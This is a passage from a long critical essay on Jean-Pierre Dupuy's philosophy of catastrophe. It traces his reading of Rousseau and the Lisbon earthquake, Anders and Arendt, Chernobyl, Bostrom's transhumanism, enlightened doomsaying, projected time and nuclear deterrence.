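Dupuy also accuses Rousseau of confusing categories, a mistake he believes disaster specialists have inherited. His example is a French association for sustainable development that wanted to retire the phrase "natural disaster". But in the passage he quotes, the association distinguishes hazard from vulnerability, the two things he says it confuses. In New Orleans, the human explanation was largely right, as the US Army Corps of Engineers acknowledged in 2006 when it accepted that its own flood defences had failed. Dupuy accepts that the critics had their reasons. His objection is better put as a worry that people who have found the human causes will think there is nothing left to come to terms with, though an editorial headline is weak evidence that they do.

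### Atrocities that look like natural disasters

Dupuy traces the opposite movement, which he calls the naturalisation of evil, to the moral catastrophes of the twentieth century. In 1958 the German philosopher Günther Anders went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki for a congress against nuclear weapons. He noted in his diary that the survivors never mentioned the culprits and showed no resentment. They spoke of the bomb as if it had been an earthquake, an asteroid or a tsunami, which Anders found incomprehensible.

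Anders also had a theory about the people who dropped the bomb. In *The Ethics of Technology before the Apocalypse* (2005), a lecture given in Innsbruck, Dupuy explains it as a gap between the German verbs *herstellen* (to make) and *vorstellen* (to imagine), because our power to make things has grown far beyond our power to imagine what they will do. Anders had written a fable about this in 1932. A woman on a high tower sees what look like a toy truck and a toy figure collide in the street below, and knows from the colour of the coat that the figure is her son. She screams that she doesn't want to go down, because down there she will go mad. In 1945 the crews over Hiroshima saw the city from six miles up, where it also seemed like a toy.

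Hannah Arendt, once married to Anders, came to a similar view from another case. In 1961 she reported on the Jerusalem trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. She attributed his part in the horror mainly to thoughtlessness, a failure to imagine what he was doing.

Dupuy takes from both of them the idea that people can now do far more harm than they intend. We usually judge a wrong by what the wrongdoer intended. When the harm is vastly greater than any malice behind it, that standard makes the guilt absurdly small, while judging by the harm makes it more than anyone can bear. Anders thought that Claude Eatherly, the pilot who had signalled that the bombing could go ahead, had judged himself by the harm. Eatherly demanded punishment, staged sham robberies, and was diagnosed as mentally ill. Anders wrote to him that his reaction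 was sane, but that what had happened was more than any one person could answer for. (The American journalist William Bradford Huie later disputed much of Eatherly's story.) Dupuy thinks that when moral language fails in this way, people borrow the language of nature.

His evidence for this last step is uneven. American occupation authorities censored writing about the bomb until 1949, which may help to explain why survivors were not used to naming culprits. The Hebrew word *shoah* means ruin or devastation, not specifically a natural disaster or tidal wave, as Dupuy says. Many Jews prefer it to "holocaust", and one common reason is that "holocaust" originally meant a burnt offering. Dupuy also attributes to Arendt the idea that a great crime offends nature, so that the earth cries out for vengeance. She was quoting the lawyer Yosal Rogat, and she introduced the idea as one that we now reject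 as barbaric, before arguing that Israel had nonetheless tried Eichmann on that ground.

Auschwitz and Hiroshima are awkward examples of evil without malice. The men who planned the genocide hated their victims. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), the philosopher Bettina Stangneth used Eichmann's post-war writings and interviews to show that he had been a committed and boastful Nazi. Dupuy says in the same lecture that the evil at Hiroshima came from an intention to do evil, and he contrasts it with the Fukushima nuclear accident, which came from an intention to do good. Arendt and Anders may still be right that many of the people needed to carry out such crimes feel no hatred. But their claim is about subordinates, and the ordinary moral categories still apply well enough to those who gave the orders.

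Dupuy's better case is the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, where nobody meant any harm. The Chernobyl Forum, which United Nations agencies set up to assess the consequences, projected about 4,000 deaths. It used a model in which the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, however small. The projection covered some 600,000 people, including about 200,000 clean-up workers and 120,000 evacuees. Millions more received very low doses, and if the model is right for them too, the total comes to thirty or forty thousand. Nobody could ever tell which cancer deaths were the extra ones, because each person's risk rose only slightly and cancer is common anyway. Dupuy accuses the experts of concluding that the extra deaths do not exist.

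Dupuy borrows his diagnosis from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore effects on a great many people just because those effects are imperceptible. The radiation agencies' partial answer is that they adopted the model out of caution and expect it to overstate the real effect at low doses. That is a reason to doubt the number, but not to treat it as zero. Dupuy assumes that the officials responsible were competent and honest, and says that French anti-nuclear activists sent him death threats for it. He thinks the officials' honesty makes matters worse, because one can remove a wicked official, whereas honest ones cannot understand why anybody is criticising them.

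### Katrina and Rousseau's one exception

Dupuy's essay on Katrina contains both movements and begins with a paradox. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were deliberate human acts, but the attackers issued no demands and seemed indifferent to whom they killed, so the attacks resembled the blind violence of an earthquake. Katrina was a storm, yet Americans treated it as something their own government had done to them. The country had united after the attacks but divided after the storm, as though the terrorists were more of an outside force than the weather.

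Dupuy then proposes to follow Rousseau's reasoning to its conclusion. He writes that Rousseau's exemption of death is now "one exception too many", since people are abandoning the idea of a natural death, like that of a natural disaster. His example is Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher at Oxford and a leading figure in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits by technology. After the 2004 tsunami, Bostrom observed that about 100,000 people die of age-related causes every day. If a tsunami about half as deadly as that one killed them daily, he said, the world would demand action at once, yet we accept the same number of deaths from old age. Dupuy was probably referring to Bostrom's short article from January 2005, *A Proactive Response to the Tsunami Disaster*.

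The comparison sounds glib by itself, but Bostrom's case is more careful than Dupuy's summary of it. In *Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension* (2005), Bostrom argues for more years of *healthy* life. Curing one disease in an old person adds little, because another soon follows, so large gains require slowing the ageing that underlies them all. He cites an estimate that only about 0.02 per cent of US National Institutes of Health spending went to basic research on ageing. He adds that there seems to be no meaningful line, at the level of cells and genes, between normal ageing and the processes that lead to disease.

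Much of the article answers objections. Some critics think it unjust to spend money on ageing while poor people lack clean water. Bostrom replies that they accept spending vast sums on cancer and heart disease in rich countries for the same purpose, and that there are less essential kinds of consumption to cut first. He says that people who think longer lives would be bad for society should, to be consistent, prefer the medical research least likely to work. He compares our acceptance of ageing to the attachment that hostages form to their captors. He also asks whether any problem that longer lives might bring is bad enough to justify sacrificing up to 100,000 lives a day to avoid solving it.

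The last question supports Dupuy's diagnosis rather well. Bostrom treats old age as something society is failing to prevent, and asks objectors to justify the deaths. This is anthropodicy, or at least the part of it that accuses humanity. But Bostrom's reasoning differs from Rousseau's. Rousseau did not count death among the evils he blamed on people because he thought it was hardly an evil, whereas Bostrom's argument requires death to be a very great one.

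Dupuy's objection to transhumanism concerns *finitude*, the fact that a human life has limits. He says human beings had found a simple and subtle way of living with this fact, which was to give it meaning. A life is a story because it has a beginning and an end. He asks how anyone can give meaning to something they are only trying to get rid of. He calls this loss of meaning a side effect of the transhumanist project, and thinks it occurs even if the project remains a dream, because people who see death only as a technical failure can no longer make sense of their own.

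This argument is more interesting than the usual one that immortals would be bored, because it concerns people who will still die at the usual age. Fight Aging!'s *Why We Need a War on Aging* (2009) responds to the usual one that boredom would threaten a single long-lived person more than someone whose friends also lived long, and that individuals should judge for themselves whether their lives have lost their meaning. This doesn't quite answer Dupuy, who is talking about a whole culture's attitude. But his argument proves less than he wants, since a life of 150 healthy years would still end, and so would still be a story. People may also be able to find meaning in what they are trying to prevent. Oncologists spend their careers fighting cancer without thinking that their patients' deaths are meaningless. Dupuy's point is strongest against someone like the American inventor Ray Kurzweil,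 who regards death at any age as a calamity and a problem to be solved, and hopes to abolish it.

Dupuy denies that he is accusing anyone of "playing God". He says that the Bible presents human beings as co-creators of the world, and that Christianity helped to strip nature of its sacred limits. He worries that a free society has to limit itself, and finds it hard to do so with nothing outside it to rely on. Rousseau wanted the laws of the city to bind people as firmly as the laws of nature do, even though people make the laws of the city themselves. Dupuy argues that this comparison no longer makes sense in a society that hopes to manufacture nature to order. He adds, following Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958), that people have always set off processes in human affairs that they could not stop, and can now do the same in nature. He says that future droughts and cyclones will be unexpected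 products of our actions. He mistakenly includes tsunamis, most of which are caused by undersea earthquakes that human action does not influence.

### Did modern thinking about catastrophe begin here?

Dupuy's reading leaves out Rousseau's religion. Dupuy's favourite quotation comes from *Emile*, Rousseau's 1762 book on education: "Man, seek the author of evil no longer; that author is yourself." The speaker is a country priest defending God's existence and justice. A few lines later he says that if we take away our errors, our vices and the work of man, "all is well". Rousseau's letter to Voltaire is also a theodicy. As Trachtenberg puts it, Rousseau could not abide the thought that God might be responsible, and he moved the blame to human beings in order to acquit God.

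Dupuy could answer that he is describing what Rousseau's argument became, whatever Rousseau meant by it. On this account, later readers kept blaming humanity but lost interest in defending God, which was the argument's original purpose. This is plausible, but evidence of such influence is hard to find, since nobody developed the passage on the houses for nearly two centuries. Modern reactions to disasters resemble Rousseau's, but this does not show that he influenced them.

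Susan Neiman, the American philosopher whose *Evil in Modern Thought* (2002) Dupuy cites alongside his own book, also starts from Lisbon but seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In her account, the earthquake helped to separate natural from moral evil. As long as people saw earthquakes as punishments for sin, the two belonged together. Afterwards, people came to see earthquakes as events with no moral meaning and to use "evil" for what humans do. The historian Mark Molesky likewise says, according to Mosaic's *The Lisbon Earthquake* (2016), that Rousseau got round Voltaire's problem by dividing evil into natural and moral kinds, whereas Dupuy accuses Rousseau of confusing the two.

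The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Neiman's is about what an earthquake means and Dupuy's is about who is responsible for the deaths. If nature has no intentions and God sends no message through an earthquake, only human beings are left to blame, so the separation Neiman describes helps make possible the confusion Dupuy criticizes. Neiman and Dupuy disagree about whether to welcome this result. Neiman sees taking responsibility for the world instead of blaming God as part of growing up, whereas Dupuy thinks people who take responsibility for everything have made themselves into a god.

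Neiman is also more cautious about treating Lisbon as a turning point. According to a 2023 review of her book in *La Vie des idées*, she rejects a simple story of rupture. The earthquake could devastate people's concepts because the successes of science had already led them to expect the social world to be as intelligible as the natural one, and had strengthened their belief in a general providence. The idea that earthquakes were divine punishment had also been rejected at least a century before Voltaire did so. In *Leibniz damnificado por el terremoto de Lisboa* (2005), Álvarez Muñoz recalls that after an earthquake destroyed Santiago de Chile in 1647, its bishop, Gaspar de Villarroel, told the survivors not to take it as a sign of God's anger. His explanation was still religious, since he called the earthquake a trial for believers.

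The most serious rival to Rousseau is Immanuel Kant, who between January and April 1756, at thirty-one, published three essays in Königsberg on earthquakes. He explained them by fires and chemical reactions in connected underground caverns. The theory was wrong, but because he thought the caverns ran parallel to the great rivers, he advised that a town in an earthquake region should not stretch along its river as Lisbon did along the Tagus. In the second essay he wrote that earthquakes had to happen from time to time, but that we did not have to build splendid houses on top of them. He noted that people in Peru built low walls and used reeds for the rest. He said that human beings must learn to adapt to nature, but that they want nature to adapt to them instead.

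Rousseau made the same argument about the houses several months later, with the same jibe about expecting nature to obey us. Probably neither man knew of the other's version. Kant too was defending providence, and he warned his readers against treating the victims as targets of divine vengeance. Álvarez Muñoz traces Kant's scientific approach back to Leibniz's *Protogaea*, a natural history of the earth. Leibniz, whose system Lisbon is supposed to have destroyed, had already given natural causes for such disasters. In the *Theodicy*, he wrote that the earth's crust probably collapsed over great cavities, so that we live on ruins, and that these upheavals made the planet fit to cultivate.

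Natural explanations of earthquakes and concern about how people build both predated Rousseau's letter, and Pombal's government was planning a safer city without help from Kant or Rousseau. Kant thought that people had built unwisely for the ground they lived on, a mistake that builders could correct. Rousseau added the accusation that a corrupt society had taught people to value their papers and money above their lives. Dupuy's anthropodicy depends on that accusation because it makes humanity answerable for its own suffering.

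## From Lisbon to enlightened doomsaying about technology

Dupuy worked out his response to catastrophe before he wrote about Lisbon. He presented a first version of *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* at a French state planning seminar on risk on 1 March 2001 and published the book in 2002. It proposed *enlightened doomsaying* (*catastrophisme éclairé*), the idea that people should treat a future catastrophe as real and fated so that the prospect moves them to avert it. In his 2005 tsunami book, he gave this proposal a history from Lisbon to Sumatra. Guillin (2020), in *Penser dans la perspective du pire*, thinks the two books probably opened the philosophical study of catastrophe in French. Since the proposal came first, a reader can accept it while rejecting Dupuy's account of Voltaire and Rousseau.

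### Disasters that nobody intends

A distinction between making and acting links Lisbon to technology. Making something, such as a table, has a purpose and an end, while acting, such as starting a feud, sets off reactions that nobody can undo. In *Existe-t-il encore des catastrophes naturelles ?*, Dupuy suggests that religion, tragedy and politics probably arose to keep acting within limits. Technology now extends this kind of action to nature, so Dupuy expects man-made droughts and storms. Dupuy calls it a "fatal presumption" to expect technology to supply the missing restraint, because technology has become a way of starting processes that nobody can stop.

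Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with Uncertainty*, apply this to nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's prediction that people who built complex automata would be as helpless before them as before complex natural phenomena. They say future engineers will know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them, so people will lose control by design rather than by error. They admit that most nanotechnology at the time consisted of new materials, whose main danger was toxicity, so their argument is more about what engineers hope to build than about any existing machine.

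By 2010 Dupuy was writing that natural and moral catastrophes would become more and more difficult to tell apart. This is hard to reconcile with his complaint that Rousseau had confused them. Dupuy can reply that a storm made worse by emissions has human causes without being anyone's crime, but Rousseau could have said much the same about an earthquake made deadlier by Lisbon's houses.

The fated catastrophe can be read as a replacement for the outside limits that Dupuy thinks modern societies have lost. This is an interpretation, since he doesn't say it outright in his essays on doomsaying, but several things support it. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (2020), he describes a group that chooses a future and then treats it as beyond its power, though everyone knows that it depends on what they do. He calls this a convention that people accept because they give it to themselves,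 which is how Rousseau had wanted the laws of the city to work. The publisher's description of *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis* also refers to a "metaphysical ruse" that turns evil into a fate people may choose to avoid. A doomsayer would speak of a future catastrophe as the survivors of Hiroshima spoke of the bomb, as a natural disaster, but would do so beforehand in order to prevent it.

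### Knowing without believing

Dupuy argues that "we do not believe what we know". In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a talk at Stanford in April 2005, he cites the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible until it began in August 1914, when he was amazed at how easily it had become a fact. Dupuy thinks catastrophes generally seem impossible until they happen and normal soon afterwards. If people prevent one, it still seems impossible, and their efforts look wasted.

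In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy adds an example from Primo Levi, the Italian writer who survived Auschwitz. Levi asked why many European Jews refused to believe in the extermination even on the railway platform at the camp. He answered with an old German adage that things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist.

Dupuy also relies on the English researcher David Fleming, who suggested that communities recognise a risk only as far as they think solutions exist. In *Living with uncertainty* (2005), a climate change paper with the same main title as the nanotechnology one, Dupuy and Grinbaum use this idea to explain why governments had done so little. Models at the time projected 1.5 to 6 °C of warming by 2100, but about half of that range came from not knowing what policies governments would adopt, so governments could hardly use that part of the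 uncertainty as a reason not to act.

### The case against precaution

Dupuy's diagnosis conflicts with the *precautionary principle*, the rule that lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave or irreversible harm. The French version, in the Barnier law of 1995, adds that the cost must be economically acceptable. Dupuy asks how anyone can judge what is proportionate to a harm of unknown size.

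He also thinks the principle misdescribes our ignorance, because its wording suggests that more research would remove it. An ecosystem may absorb damage for centuries and then collapse at some threshold, with warning signs appearing only when it is too late. Other events are unpredictable for logical reasons. If everyone learned when a financial bubble would burst, it would burst at once. And people who do not know they are ignorant of something cannot tell that the principle applies.

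Another objection concerns *moral luck*, the idea that we judge people partly by results they did not control. Suppose two-thirds of the balls in an urn are black. Betting on black is rational, even if a white ball comes out. But we judge a drunk driver who skids across an empty crossing less harshly than one who kills a child there, although both took the same risk. Dupuy thinks humanity's choice of technological development resembles the driver's case, so only later generations can judge it.

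His main objection is that people fail to act because they cannot believe in the disaster they know about, and that scientific uncertainty is "at most an alibi" for them.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. Research can often narrow the range in which a threshold lies, and people cannot use moral luck to decide what to do, since it concerns only how posterity will judge them. The objection about belief is better, but it is still useful to take away an excuse for inaction. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. The treaty's preamble refers to "precautionary measures". So precaution has sometimes worked, at least where people thought a solution was within reach, as Fleming's idea would predict.

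### Jonah and Noah

Dupuy uses two biblical prophets to explain what he wants instead. God orders Jonah to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. Jonah runs away at first but later delivers the message, and the people repent and God spares them. Shores (2022) explains in *Diabolical Diagramming* that Dupuy thinks Jonah fled because he foresaw that God would spare the city, which would make him a false prophet. Any prophet of doom faces this problem, because a warning that prevents the disaster also makes the prediction false.

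Anders tells his own version of the Noah story. Noah is tired of giving warnings that nobody takes seriously, so he puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only a man mourning his child or wife may wear. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. Noah says that they have, and when they ask when, he answers "Tomorrow". He tells them that the day after tomorrow the flood will be something that has been, and nobody will be left to mourn. He goes home and washes off the ashes. That evening a carpenter knocks at his door and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false".

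Noah persuades the carpenter, where his warnings had failed, by making him look back on the flood from a day after it, without giving him any new information. Greenpeace tried something similar at the Copenhagen climate summit of 2009, with posters showing world leaders ten years older and apologising for having done nothing. On the same posters, it urged the leaders to act and "change the future". Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, doubts that many people there noticed the paradox in that phrase, which is that a future already settled cannot change.

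The parable fits Rousseau better than Dupuy acknowledges. In building an ark, the carpenter makes people less vulnerable to the flood but doesn't prevent it, much as lighter houses would have made Lisbon's residents less vulnerable to the earthquake.

### Two pictures of time

Dupuy calls the ordinary picture of time *occurring time*. The past is fixed, the future branches, and a catastrophe that people prevent remains a branch they did not take. A warning in this picture is conditional rather than a true prediction. The French traffic service Bison futé tells drivers how bad the roads will be if they don't change their plans, and nobody says it was wrong when they do change them. Dupuy sees no logical problem with this picture, but he objects that it always lets people suppose they are on one of the safe branches.

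His alternative, *projected time*, is a loop. People take the future as fixed and react to it, and their reactions bring it about. No other future is possible, so anything that never happens was impossible all along. Ordinary prevention makes no sense here, because it requires a catastrophe that could have happened but didn't.

Dupuy holds that people's actions cause the future even though it is already fixed and would have been the same had they acted otherwise. Oedipus, for example, brought about his fate by trying to escape it. Dupuy distinguishes whether one event causes another from whether the second would have been different without the first. Shores, writing in Ankara, illustrates the distinction with his own location. If he were in New York now, he could not have been in Ankara a second ago, but his being in Ankara now does not *cause* him to have been there a second ago.

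Anyone who makes a forecast in projected time therefore has to find a *fixed point*, a future that people will produce by reacting to the forecast. Dupuy's favourite example is French economic planning under Pierre Massé. The economist Roger Guesnerie described its aim as producing an image of the future attractive enough for people to want it and credible enough for them to bring it about. If firms believe a growth forecast and invest to meet the expected demand, the growth may well follow.

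Doom is harder to forecast in this way, as a comparison of three announcements shows:

| What everyone expects | How people react | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe | They do everything to prevent it | No catastrophe, so the forecast was false |
| Safety | They neglect the danger | Catastrophe, so the forecast was false |
| Safety, barring an accident | They stay on guard | Safety, barring an accident, so the forecast was true |

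Dupuy's solution, in the last row, keeps the catastrophe in the future, but only as an accident with a very small weight, which he writes as ε. He says deterrence works with weight 1 − ε because it fails with weight ε. If ε were zero, the future would contain no catastrophe to fear, and people would stop taking precautions. He denies that ε measures the chance of taking a bad branch, since projected time has no branches. The catastrophe and its absence are both in the future, like two superposed states in quantum mechanics. In 2020 he added that this weight is not a probability, and that for a world nuclear war it should be infinitesimal.

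Ordinary probabilities can also produce a fixed point, without the quantum comparison. Suppose a town that neglects its dykes has a 60 per cent chance of flooding, and a town that does everything possible has none. If people's effort, as a share of the maximum, equals the risk they expect, the only forecast that stays accurate once they respond to it is 37.5 per cent. They then make 37.5 per cent of the possible effort, which cuts the original 60 per cent risk by that share, to 37.5 per cent. If people are more easily alarmed, so that their effort rises steadily to the maximum at an expected risk of 1 per cent, the fixed point falls to just under 1 per cent.

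So the remaining danger depends on how readily people respond. To make it infinitesimal, they would have to put almost the greatest possible effort into preventing almost no risk, which is hard to expect of people who ignore disasters they know are coming. Dupuy would answer that they respond to the catastrophe's place in the future, not to its probability. He would then need to explain why a catastrophe with an infinitesimal weight should frighten them.

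### Nuclear deterrence

Dupuy's model case is mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear power threatens to destroy the other if attacked. But carrying out the threat would be suicidal and would save nobody, so the enemy has little reason to believe it. Inference's *MAD Made World* describes one answer, Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory". Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything. Other strategists concluded that intentions hardly matter, because the weapons are frightening enough by themselves. In 1973 the American strategist Bernard Brodie expressed an idea very close to Dupuy's ε when he wrote that deterrence works well partly because people fear it might fail.

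The Cold War also had many *near misses*, when nuclear war almost began. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, concluded that the world had simply been lucky and that deterrence did not work. Dupuy suggests that the near misses may have protected us by keeping leaders from growing complacent. He compares the near misses to his daughter's flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, the day before a plane on the same route disappeared into the sea. He asks whether he would have been as shaken if she had flown a year earlier.

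This is plausible as psychology, but the absence of nuclear war fits McNamara's explanation as well as Dupuy's. Even a constant 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year would amount to about 63 per cent over a century. In a passage that Shores quotes, Dupuy himself says that fate may forget about us for a very long time, "but not forever". On that view, doomsaying postpones the catastrophe, and whether this is enough depends on what people do with the extra time.

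### Objections and replies

Many readers will suspect that the construction is incoherent. Shores considers a simple version in which the catastrophe is bound to come one day and people keep putting it off. Dupuy does not accept this version as it stands, because an event cannot be both fated and avoided, and because people might give up. In the fuller version, people choose a date and say that the catastrophe will necessarily have happened by then. If the date passes without a catastrophe, their statement becomes false, but Dupuy holds that it was true when they made it.

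Shores thinks this makes the theory logically consistent, but he points out that after several safe dates, people would have a record of predicted futures that never arrived, which looks much like a set of untaken branches. He also asks why they shouldn't simply focus on a safe future. Dupuy generally replies that a metaphysics must be consistent and useful but need not be true. He cites the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said we may choose one geometry over another for its convenience.

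That reply creates a new difficulty, because it is hard to fear a future that one has adopted because it is useful. Dupuy admits that a prophet's ruse works better when the audience doesn't know about it. He prefers a democratic version that everyone knows about, and French planning suggests that people can knowingly coordinate on a forecast. But firms wanted the growth in the plan, and they could believe in it without changing their view of time.

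Critics also worry that talk of fate will make people give up. Dupuy has the same worry about the French *collapsologues*, who expect industrial civilisation to collapse. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that collapse was certain by about 2030 and that people could now change its course only marginally. In reply, Dupuy cites the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who said that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, while people who are certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. Some collapsologues credit Dupuy with the idea that the best way to avoid a catastrophe is to regard it as certain. He calls this absurd, because a future can be *necessary* without anyone being *certain* of it. But the misreading is partly his own fault, since he subtitled his 2002 book "when the impossible is certain". He also relies mostly on parables to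 argue about whether dire forecasts rouse people or paralyse them, which is an empirical question.

A more practical objection is that the theory gives no guidance on which catastrophe to heed or what to give up to avoid it. Dupuy concedes that it is "not a blueprint for political action". In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, an admiring review of the English translation of the 2002 book, Childs wishes Dupuy had distinguished more clearly between natural, human-caused and hybrid catastrophes. Shores points out that Dupuy needs people to agree on a shared future, while some of the most powerful people profit from fossil fuels and may hope to shelter from the consequences. Shores prefers a branching future, because people facing such opponents need to think the outcome is still open.

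Dupuy's later work makes it harder to choose which catastrophe to treat as fated. In *« Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement »* (2022), he says we should perhaps fear a long decline more than a sudden end, since human beings can adapt to terrible conditions. A slow decline has no "day after tomorrow" from which Noah could look back. Dupuy also discusses Bostrom's concept of existential risk, which covers both human extinction and a permanent failure to reach a posthuman condition. Reaching that condition requires synthetic biology, nanobiotechnology and artificial intelligence, and Dupuy says transhumanists readily admit that this path maximises the risk of extinction. But they could use his method too, by treating humanity's failure to become posthuman as the fated catastrophe and speeding up the same technologies to avert it. Dupuy offers no rule for choosing between that catastrophe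 and extinction.

The last objection is that prophets of doom lose credibility when doom doesn't come. Dupuy usually answers by quoting the German philosopher Hans Jonas, who said it would be unjust to mock them afterwards, because "to have been wrong may have been their merit". That is true of some prophets, but those whose warnings were baseless can use the same defence. To tell them apart, one has to find out whether people did something that stopped the disaster, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

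Dupuy gave a better answer in 2022, borrowed from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot. A sailor in thick fog does not know whether he is on a pond, a lake or an ocean. The longer he sails without seeing the far shore, the more reason he has to think that he is on an ocean and the shore is a long way off. If the chance of a voyage lasting more than *t* days falls in proportion to 1/*t*², a sailor who has been out for ten days should expect another ten, and one who has been out for a hundred should expect another hundred. If the shore represents the catastrophe, sailors therefore feel safest just before they reach it. According to Dupuy, Mandelbrot showed that the time before a financial bubble bursts follows this pattern. Dupuy does not show that climatic or nuclear disasters follow it, but where they do, a long calm is no evidence that the people who raised the alarm were wrong.
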